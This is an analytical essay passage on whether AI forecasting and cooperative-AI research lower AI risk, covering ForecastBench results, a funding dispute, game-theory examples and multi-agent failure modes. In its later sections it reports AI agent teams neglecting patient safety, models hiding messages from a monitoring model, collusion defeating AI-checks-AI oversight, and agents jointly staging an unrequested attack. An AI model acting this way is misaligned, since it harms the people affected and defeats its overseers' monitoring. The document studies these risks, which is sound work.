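Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at another. An AI forecaster could predict elections very well and AI progress poorly. Most of the evidence from 2026 concerns AI forecasters, because anyone can score their predictions once the outcomes are known. There appears to be no comparable public test of advisory tools, perhaps because the quality of a question is much harder to score than a probability.

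### From a forecast to a safer decision

For a forecast to lower the risk from AI, five things have to happen:

1. The forecast is more accurate than what the decision-maker would otherwise have believed.
2. The decision-maker sees it in time.
3. The decision-maker trusts it.
4. The decision-maker acts differently because of it.
5. The act lowers the risk.

Suppose the chances of these steps are 90%, 30%, 30%, 20% and 60%, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The forecast would then help about 1% of the time. Perfect accuracy would raise this only to about 1.1%, while doubling the chance that the decision-maker sees the forecast would raise it to about 1.9%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why more accuracy may add little once forecasts are already good.

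Even a trusted forecast often does not change a decision. If delaying a model's release would cost a company £10 million and prevent an accident costing £100 million, the company should delay whenever the chance of the accident is above 10%. A forecast that moves the company's estimate from 30% to 33% would not change the decision, but one that moves it from 8% to 12% would.

Better forecasts could also increase the risk from AI. They might make a company that overestimates its rivals feel less pressure to rush, as Woodside and Hendrycks hoped, but a company that underestimates its rivals might speed up when it learns how advanced they are.

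### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

The best-known test of AI forecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions about events that had not yet happened, so no model could have learned the answers in training. The paper compared models with expert forecasters and the general public on 200 questions from the set.

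The benchmark has two types of question. Dataset questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern one-off events. For market questions, forecasters also see the site's price or crowd estimate from ten days before their forecasts are due.

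The experts are superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They answered only once, in July 2024, and the newest AI systems have answered different questions. The institute therefore adjusts the scores for difficulty. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, explains the calculation for market questions on the main leaderboard:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(B − M + C))

B is the forecaster's average Brier score, M is the market's Brier score on the same questions, and C is the market's average over all the market questions. A higher index is better. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, and C was 0.0769 in August 2026. The sum under the root is 0.0596, which gives an index of 75.6.

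| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Answering 50% every time | About 50 |
| The benchmark's own models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

### What the 2026 results show about accuracy

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI, a forecasting company, had the top system, and entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also met that standard. Cassi's system was the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

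"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute's tests did not rule out equal accuracy, with p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the others. Small or noisy samples can produce the same result even when accuracy differs. The institute acknowledged that comparisons with its 2024 human forecasts become less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

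Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating usually improve accuracy. It sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the criticism is fair. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the comparison favours people in one respect, because it sets one model against the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several models.

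The forecasters' reliance on the market price is a more serious problem. Dominus examined 527 entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. None demonstrably beat it after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. A leader in a sudden crisis may have no market price to start from. Without one, the benchmark's own models did little better than guessing, but they also lacked the tools that the leading entries use. Those tools matter, since *AIA Forecaster* (2025) identifies effective search as arguably the most critical part of forecasting.

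The test questions also differ from those that leaders face. *AIA Forecaster* notes that ForecastBench has included questions about chess players' ratings, and that a Metaculus series for AI forecasters has included questions about podcast rankings. Accuracy on such questions is some evidence of general forecasting skill, but weak evidence of how well a system would forecast a border crisis.

Tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, test people and AI systems on the same questions at the same time. Professional forecasters were well ahead until recently. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a team of professionals outscored a team of the best bots in every quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and its lead was largest in the last quarter. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) still projected that AI models would not pass its professionals until mid-2027.

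The bots then improved quickly in open competition. The best one came ninth of 2,975 entrants in a contest on the events of 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419* (2026). A bot from the startup Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup. In the summer Cup, which ended in September, AI systems came first, second and fifth, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, the questions covered only four months, and a single cup involves a lot of luck.

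These results make it likely that the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as very good human ones on short-range questions with plenty of public information. The results don't show how accurate the systems would be on questions about the next decade.

### Whether developers will supply it anyway

If forecasting skill simply improves as models become more capable, as much of the evidence suggests, AI companies will supply it without help from safety donors. Before the July results, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that the remaining gap between models and superforecasters equalled about a year of general progress in language models. It extrapolated that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

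Specialised work does improve forecasts, but mostly by producing gains sooner than general models would. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander cites a Metaculus estimate that extra forecasting software gives the same gain as nine months of progress in the underlying model. In a later post, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, he wrote that general models were only about six months behind specialised ones. One man in Texas built the bot that won the summer Cup, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

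One result suggests that the choice of method still matters. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* compared its method with leading rivals on 400 past ForecastBench questions. Only the new method significantly beat a simple baseline with no language model, which used past frequencies for dataset questions and the crowd's estimate for the others.

This evidence weakens critics' argument that forecasting research would speed up general capabilities, because most of the specialised work adds search and software to existing models. Woodside and Hendrycks made the same point in 2022, when they described much of the work as engineering. The evidence also weakens their argument that the field is neglected. They considered the task fairly far beyond the models of the time and thought few people cared about it. Neither is true now, so the field is much less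 neglected than they thought.

Startups already sell forecasts. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch can produce one in about ten minutes for a few dollars. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of Preseen says hedge funds are the quickest to buy. Mantic, a British competitor, has also worked for the British government. Hanania writes in *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* that Metaculus has its own tool, Autocast, which can forecast almost any question a user asks.

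A safety donor could still fund research on whether forecasts are reliable enough for policy. Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how likely a serious accident would be if a government required outside testing of AI models. Companies already offer conditional forecasts. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them, about a year before Alexander's later article, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions.

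An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead a policymaker who wants to know what a rule would cause. For example, governments might require testing only after models have become more dangerous. Accidents would then be more common where testing was required, even if the testing prevented some of them. In any historical case, researchers can observe only what happened with the rule or without it, not both. To study this problem, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play it out many times. The results may not carry over to governments, but hedge funds have little reason to pay for or publish such tests, so safety money is better spent on these tests than on another small gain in accuracy on ordinary questions.

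### Whether decision-makers see and trust forecasts

Cheaper forecasts should reach more decision-makers. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that using forecasts may be harder than producing them. Decision-makers often don't know what to do with the probability of one outcome. They also need to know why that outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely.

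AI forecasters can explain their reasoning and answer follow-up questions, which makes them more like advisory tools. People may trust them more as a result, though a fluent explanation can also make a bad forecast persuasive.

Alexander's own experience shows how hard it can be to trust AI forecasts. He asked two AI forecasting systems how likely the United States and China were to agree to a treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centers. FutureSearch's system estimated 1% and Preseen's estimated 2.2%. His movement had recently put much of its money and effort into such a treaty. He decided that the systems were probably not good at this kind of question, and he admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

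He may have been right to doubt them, because nobody has tested AI forecasters on many questions like that one. The effort can also be worthwhile despite a low probability of success, since a small chance of a very valuable treaty can justify a lot of work. But if an enthusiast dismisses an unwelcome forecast, a minister with less interest in the subject may do so more readily.

### The 2026 dispute over funding

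The most detailed public argument about whether forecasts change decisions began in spring 2026. Abramovitch (2026), in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, claimed that effective altruist funders had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and gotten little from it. He had once been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, a prediction site, so he had some reason to want forecasting to seem important.

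Abramovitch compared forecasting with charities whose results people can count, such as malaria programmes that have saved about 200,000 lives. After so much spending on forecasting, he expected to find forecasts that had demonstrably improved decisions, but he found hardly any. He noted that most of the money had gone to platforms and tools. If forecasts were useful, he argued, funders would pay forecasting teams directly or subsidise markets on important questions. He thought forecasting had become part of the movement's culture because it was fun and felt productive.

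Abramovitch's total was rough. He had written that the Swift Centre, which applies forecasting to organisations' decisions, had received millions in funding. A representative of the centre replied that it had not, and that most of its income came from clients. Abramovitch accepted this and said he would correct the post, explaining that he had added up grants in Coefficient Giving's spreadsheets. The mistake probably changes the total only slightly, but nobody else seems to have checked the rest.

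The total also depends on what counts as forecasting. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund, which has since closed, granted $15.9 million in 2025. One commenter estimated that perhaps $10 million a year of the money for AI and the long-term future went to forecasting, but only if *AI 2027* and METR's evaluations of AI models were included. Abramovitch thought the amount was closer to $25 million, and said that even more forecasting money was classed under AI safety funds. If he is right, closing one forecasting fund would not end the spending. But if METR's work is counted, forecasting looks expensive partly because the total includes research that many people value for other reasons.

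Josh Rosenberg, who heads the Forecasting Research Institute, shared many of these concerns but thought forecasting had achieved more than Abramovitch acknowledged. He said the institute had informed AI companies' policies on which safeguards their models need as they become more capable. He said it had also advised senior US national security officials and informed research at US and British government agencies, though he could not make most of the details public.

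He did give one example that outsiders can partly check. In an earlier tournament, the institute asked experts and superforecasters about existential risks, and they predicted that AI systems would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. That prediction helped inspire a Coefficient Giving call for proposals for better benchmarks, and the call cites the tournament. In this case, a forecast reached a funder, who trusted it and acted on it. The example doesn't show whether the new benchmarks lowered the risk from AI, or whether the funder would have issued the call anyway.

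Rosenberg also mentioned citations in newspapers and in major reports such as the *International AI Safety Report*. Citations show that people saw the research, but not that anyone changed a decision because of it. Another commenter said the forecast *AI 2027* had changed the debate, and believed the US vice president had read it. Even if he had, the scenario could have made him more cautious or more eager to win an AI race.

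Rosenberg conceded several flaws:

- Typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and the institute had not yet identified whom to trust instead.
- Conditional forecasts did not always fit what decision-makers needed.
- Forecasts worked best alongside detailed research, which often didn't exist.
- The impact of forecasting research had fallen far short of what he had long hoped for, and he was uncertain whether it would be large enough in future.

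Neither side's evidence settles the dispute. Abramovitch's failure to find public successes counts for less if the most important clients demand secrecy, but secrecy also keeps anyone from checking Rosenberg's claims. An independent evaluator could interview the clients in confidence and publish a judgment without revealing the details. The evaluator would have to ask what the clients would have done without the forecasts, because they may remember the advice as useful and forget that they had already made up their minds.

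Influencing a company could also do harm. One reader suggested that the institute might have made AI companies' safety policies worse, because superforecasters in its tournament on existential risks had thought that AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction. Rosenberg replied that the work had mostly dealt with biological and cyber risks, on which superforecasters and specialists tended to agree. Their agreement is reassuring, but both groups could be wrong.

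A commenter who studies forecasts in economics described plans for a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions in the field. In such a trial, researchers could give forecasts to some officials but not others and compare their choices. This would be better evidence than either testimonials or their absence, though researchers would still have to establish whether the different choices were safer.

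The most useful comment for advisory tools came from someone at the charity Founders Pledge, who had investigated a grant to start a forecasting practice at an international security think tank. Almost everyone interviewed valued the process of writing useful questions, bringing disagreements into the open and breaking an argument into parts, and saw good forecasts as something like a side effect. The commenter doubted that more precise calibration was worth funding, because they knew of no important institution that acted differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one.

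The dispute was mainly about human forecasters and the platforms they use, so it is less relevant to research on AI forecasters. Rosenberg expected AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster, and to let policy researchers add confidential documents. In response to a similar argument, Abramovitch said that if AI systems are going to use forecasts, they will also make them, so donors can wait. That reply is persuasive for ordinary forecasting skill, but it doesn't cover research into which forecasts deserve trust.

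### Forecasts of AI progress

The most useful forecasts for AI safety would often be about AI itself, which forecasters have a poor record of predicting. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' seven famous Millennium Problems that year. Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup.

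Some experts don't think these failures show a faulty method. Events with a 5% chance do happen, and advances in AI are closely related. The chance of three such events all happening would be about 1 in 8,000 if they were independent, but could be as high as 1 in 20 if the same breakthrough would cause all of them. Several surprises may therefore reflect a single mistake. But forecasters who make the same mistake for several years should still widen their estimates.

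Another explanation is that good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little for the present case. This works well for elections but less well for a technology that changes unusually fast. People who extrapolated AI trends have sometimes done better. The parity that the institute reported in July fell within the range of dates it had earlier extrapolated, although its central date was four months too late.

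Using AI forecasters doesn't solve the problem, because they have made similar errors. Alexander asked the institute's experts whether someone could tell an AI forecaster to assume fast progress. They said the forecaster would raise its estimates on every AI question without working out what fast progress would imply. Forecasts are therefore least reliable on some of the questions that matter most here, and the usual error is dangerous because it leads companies and governments to prepare too late.

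### False security

Nassim Taleb objects that people who rely on forecasts become more exposed to rare disasters. Scoring rules make this problem easy to miss. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening in a year and a forecaster says 0.1%, the error adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to the expected Brier score for that question. The gap between superforecasters and the best language models was 0.017, about 200 times as large, when the institute predicted parity for November 2026. A forecaster could therefore underestimate every such catastrophe tenfold with little effect on their leaderboard rank.

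The same mistake could be very costly for a government. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a precaution that prevents it costs $500 million a year. If the annual chance of the catastrophe is 1%, the expected loss is $1 billion a year and the precaution is worth buying. At 0.1%, the expected loss is $100 million a year and the precaution looks wasteful. A government that trusted the forecaster because of a good record on elections might cancel the precaution. Woodside and Hendrycks listed the related criticism that benchmarks would need decades of historical data to test forecasts of such events.

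However, leaders who ignore forecasts still have to guess. Anyone who decides against a precaution is implicitly assuming that the danger is small, and others can at least challenge an explicit probability. Taleb's argument is better as a warning against removing safeguards because of a forecast than as a reason to do without forecasts. For example, an AI company could use forecasts to decide which dangers to test for first, and still prepare its safeguards well before forecasters expect them to be needed.

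## Cooperation: whether aligned systems still need it

Two governments can believe the same accurate forecast of a disaster and still fail to prevent it because each wants the other to pay. Cooperation research studies such failures. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) defines problems of cooperation as situations in which agents have opportunities to improve their joint welfare but can't easily take them. The agents may be people, organisations or machines.

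A critic might expect successful alignment research to make cooperation research unnecessary. If every AI system did what its user wanted, the systems would presumably cooperate whenever their users wanted them to.

### Three kinds of cooperation

AI systems can cooperate with one another. In an example from Dafoe and colleagues, a self-driving car must cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another car will make room only if the first commits to moving on rather than staying in the other car's lane.

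AI systems can also cooperate with people, which takes different skills. Self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles have struggled with assertive human drivers, who may do something as subtle as inching forward at an intersection. Finally, AI can help people cooperate with one another, for example through translation software or an assistant that drafts treaties.

Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem, because the person's preferences take priority over the machine's. Cooperation is mainly a "horizontal" problem, because the preferences of several parties all count. Successful alignment gives a person and their machine the same goal, but it doesn't determine how the two will interact with everyone else.

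Agents usually have something to gain from cooperating. If two players each have two options and rank the four possible outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have some interest in common. Machine learning researchers have nonetheless paid a lot of attention to games of pure conflict, such as chess and Go. Dafoe and colleagues estimated that when machine learning papers cite work on multiple agents, 10–15% of those citations are to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers.

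### Two aligned systems that both lose

Suppose two rival AI companies, A and B, each let an AI agent decide whether to test a new model for six more months or release it now. Each agent is perfectly aligned with its principal, the company it acts for, and both companies care only about profit. The table gives invented profits in millions of pounds, with company A's first.

| | B tests | B releases |
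|---|---|---|
| A tests | 60, 60 | 10, 80 |
| A releases | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

If B tests, A earns £80 million by releasing and £60 million by testing. If B releases, A earns £30 million by releasing and £10 million by testing. A's agent should therefore release no matter what B does, and the same is true for B's agent. Each company then earns £30 million, when each would have earned £60 million if both had tested. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma. The public may lose even more, because the table leaves out any harm the untested models do to other people.

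Better alignment would not help. If A's agent chose to test, it would cost its company £20 million whatever B did, and the company could fairly complain that the agent was not serving it. The answer changes only if the companies care about each other. If A values each pound of B's profit at w pounds of its own, then its agent should test when B tests if

60 + 60w > 80 + 10w

which means w must be above 0.4. The threshold is the same when B releases. Few companies care that much about a rival's profits.

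Dafoe and colleagues discuss another way out, a conditional commitment in which A's agent binds itself to test if and only if B's agent does. B's agent then has to choose between £60 million and £30 million, so it tests. This works only if B's agent has good reason to believe the commitment.

Repeated dealings can also help. Suppose each agent expects its rival to respond to one early release by releasing early in every later round. Releasing early then gains £20 million once but loses £30 million in each later round, so testing pays if the chance of a further round is always at least 40%. This deterrent disappears if an early release could cause a catastrophe that leaves no later rounds. A regulator could also cancel the gain from releasing early by fining early releases more than £20 million.

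Such cases help explain why Woodside and Hendrycks considered cooperation the strand of systemic safety most targeted at existential risk from AI. They warned that even if each superintelligence were fully aligned with one person, the systems and their owners could still end up in "game-theoretic tragedies". They thought a world with many such systems was likely, partly because people would not want to hand all control to a single system.

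Their hope that cooperating AIs could restrain a power-seeking one depends on the group being stronger than the power-seeker. They therefore suggested tracking the chips used for AI so that no single system could become stronger than the rest combined. They also observed that the person with the highest IQ does not rule the world. This is not very reassuring, since a superintelligence could be much further ahead of other systems than any person is ahead of other people.

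Woodside and Hendrycks gave cooperation their lowest rating for tractability because it was hard to do meaningful research on several agents making long series of decisions in 2022. Language-model agents have since made these experiments much easier to run.

### Three failures and seven risk factors

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), published by the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong. It leaves out dangers that would arise in much the same way with a single AI system and sorts the rest into three kinds of failure.

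The first is miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal choose incompatible actions. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which told drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which told them to move left. The two specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The experiment was small and used an old model, but each specialised model was following the rules it had learned, so better driving by either one alone would not have fixed the problem.

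Conflict is a failure between agents whose goals differ but partly overlap, as in the game between the two AI companies. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome that could be better for at least one party without being worse for another, so it covers overfishing as well as war. They cite a 2024 study that put 15 language models in charge of shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time, though newer models may do better.

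The remaining failure is collusion, in which agents cooperate when people need them to compete or to check one another. After German petrol stations began using automatic pricing software, margins rose by 28% in markets with only two stations. This is evidence that the programs learned to keep prices high, though they were much simpler than today's language models.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven risk factors, most of which can contribute to more than one kind of failure.

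| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | An agent knows something that others don't and may have reason to hide it |
| Network effects | A small change in a few agents or their connections changes how the whole group behaves |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours agents that behave badly towards others |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep reacting to one another and create a feedback loop |
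| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make believable promises, or can make believable threats |
| Emergent agency | A group develops abilities or goals that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Agents attack in groups, or one compromised agent endangers the others |

The factors can combine. Two agents might come into conflict because each misjudges what the other wants, then escalate because each reacts to the other's last move. Much of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from simple systems and simulations, so it shows they are possible but not how often they would cause serious harm.

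### When a team is less safe than one agent

Agents can also fail as a group when they share a goal and belong to the same principal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model. The study tested five models, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and team design.

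In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, which would be fatal if missed. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. The 100 test patients included 28 with sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals and had to decide which mattered more.

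Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a sepsis detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. An operator therefore could not have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

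Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents caught an average of 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. After the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference was about 4 points and no longer statistically significant. The explanation worked less well for the news recommender.

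Neither asking agents to review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one programmer became responsible for meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code.

This is good evidence that a model that behaves safely on its own may not do so in a team. It is weaker evidence about the game between rival companies, because all the agents worked for the same side. The study also covered only Claude models, and some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes them. A company that deploys such teams has its own reasons to assign responsibility clearly, so the finding is a weaker argument for funding from safety donors than an experiment on rival principals would be.

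### Whether capable systems would work it out themselves

A capable agent could understand the game between the two companies and look for a way out of it. Hammond and colleagues partly agree. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. But they warn that greater capability could make conflict and collusion worse, because those problems come from the agents' incentives.

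Even a perfectly aligned agent can miss a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose a buyer's agent wants a piece of land that is worth £90,000 to the buyer. The owner's minimum price is either £20,000 or £60,000, and the agent thinks the two are equally likely. If the agent can make only one offer, £60,000 is certain to succeed and gains the buyer £30,000. An offer of £20,000 succeeds half the time and gains £70,000 when it does, for an average of £35,000. A perfectly aligned agent should therefore make the lower offer. Half the time the owner will refuse it, and the two sides will lose a sale that would have left them £30,000 better off in total.

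More rounds of bargaining could help, but the owner would still have a reason to exaggerate their minimum price. Economists have shown that when buyer and seller each have private information, no bargaining procedure can in general guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens. The same difficulty can lead to war when states are unsure of each other's strength or aims.

AI agents may have ways out that people lack. An agent could let another agent inspect its code, which would make a conditional commitment easier to believe. Two copies of the same model might also expect to make the same choice. If company A's agent thinks there is a probability q that B's agent will choose as it does, it would expect to do better by testing when

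60q + 10(1 − q) > 30q + 80(1 − q)

which means q must be above 70%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since A's choice does not cause B's. Hammond and colleagues describe much of the work on making commitments credible as still theoretical. Turning it into something that rival companies could use is a reasonable job for cooperation research.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a different version of the objection in a comment on *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He argued that if each system were aligned with its user, companies and governments could use AI as they use other tools, and agents could represent people in markets and democracies. He agreed that institutions would need to improve but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it. He also thought it very important to make AI better at tasks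 that help guide society in a good direction, which would include some work on helping people cooperate.

Christiano's argument is convincing where institutions already work. Courts enforce contracts between companies, and a regulator could fine the company that skipped its tests. The argument is less convincing for countries that recognise no common authority, or for agents that act too fast for a court or regulator to respond.

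Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, thought that any sufficiently capable AI might be good at coordination, but that this was not guaranteed. She added that if the alignment of individual systems were flawed, people might be safer with systems that coordinated badly. The value of teaching AI systems to cooperate therefore depends partly on how well alignment research has gone.

### Critch's assessment

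Andrew Critch, whose post Christiano and Kosoy were answering, agreed that alignment is not enough but was unenthusiastic about much research on cooperation between machines. He argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that most alignment research deals with one person and one AI system. He considered such research a useful first step towards a world of many people and many systems, but inadequate to protect humanity on its own.

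One of his reasons was scale. If AI systems carry out a risky kind of operation a million times, people can be 55% sure of avoiding disaster only if each operation is about 99.99994% safe:

0.9999994^1,000,000 ≈ 0.55

Critch scored research areas out of 10 for how helpful they were to existential safety. He gave his highest score, 8, to accountability and interpretability. He gave 7 to computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, and 6 to fairness. He thought technical research could help most by preparing for demands that society would later make of AI companies. A company can easily dismiss a demand as impossible if the necessary methods are ten years away, but not if researchers have already published them.

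Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored low because he expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines that might endanger people. He saw the most promise in getting independently trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, which could prevent destructive conflicts. But he feared that even this work could help machines cooperate in ways that excluded people, who might gradually lose influence.

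When Christiano questioned Critch's priorities, Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful personal agent would not automatically make society healthier. He wanted systems that fit into society and that outsiders could inspect and see were working fairly. Otherwise, he expected people to fight over what the systems were doing and whom they served.

Critch made this assessment in 2020, before companies widely used language-model agents. Even so, it shows that someone can accept the lesson of the two companies' game and still prefer research on accountability to research on machines that bargain.

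### Skill at cooperating and skill at colluding

Dafoe and colleagues acknowledged the problem that worried Critch, which is that the skills agents need to cooperate can also help them do harm. An agent that understands what others want can use that knowledge to find a fair bargain or to exploit a weakness. The ability to make believable promises also lets an agent make believable threats, and better ways to establish trust help criminals work together.

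Collusion could undermine safety methods as well as markets, because some of these methods use one AI system to check another and fail if the two work together. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers asked one language model to hide a message for another in ordinary-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18% of the time, but the older GPT-2 showed no such ability. The models were following instructions, so the experiment tested their ability to do this, not their inclination. In the Hugging Face break-in, however, OpenAI's agents worked together on an attack that nobody had asked for.

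Woodside and Hendrycks replied that some cooperative dispositions don't help agents collude. An agent inclined to help strangers will cooperate with a large group that anyone can join, whereas colluders favour a particular group and often depend on secrecy. Training agents to be honest should therefore support cooperation and make collusion harder.

This is a good reason to prefer research on general dispositions to research that only makes agents better negotiators. But such research doesn't remove the danger. Pricing programs can keep prices high by reacting to each other, without any secret agreement for an honest agent to reveal. An agent that readily helps strangers might also help another AI system get around its safeguards, unless its training made clear that human oversight came first.

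Dafoe and colleagues offered a broader defense. They hypothesized that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. They argued that the benefits add up when everyone gets better at cooperating, whereas the gains mostly cancel out when everyone gets better at making threats. They gave nuclear deterrence as an example of destructive abilities cancelling out, although the false alarms of the Cold War suggest that luck may also have helped prevent nuclear war.

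The case for counting cooperation research as safety work is strongest for tools that help people cooperate and for agents that people can still supervise. If AI systems become much better than people at dealing with one another, the gains are not widely shared, and nothing offsets the systems' advantage over people. Dafoe and colleagues suggested looking for methods that favour cooperation over coercion. Contracts that bind several parties, for example, may be safer than devices that let one party commit itself alone, because a party can use such a commitment to threaten others.

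### Connections that spread failures

Cooperation can also make agents depend on one another, so that one agent's mistake becomes everyone's problem. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of a serious error in a given week. If they work separately, people should expect about one error a week and can deal with it where it happens. If they are linked so tightly that any error stops them all, the chance that the whole group fails is

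1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%

This is what Perrow called tight coupling, but between software agents rather than pumps and valves. Hammond and colleagues list the 2010 "flash crash" as a real case involving network effects and feedback. American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes.

The objection is strongest against projects that create new connections between agents. If every agent relied on the same reputation system, for example, an attacker who falsified one agent's record could mislead all the others. The objection is weaker against research on agents that companies are already connecting for commercial reasons, because those agents will affect one another whether or not anyone studies them. Copies of the same model can also make the same mistake at the same time without being connected.

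Hammond and colleagues recommend research on how to monitor networks of agents and keep them stable. Before a shared reputation system is deployed, researchers could add false records to a simulated version, count how many agents act on them, and measure how long people take to notice.
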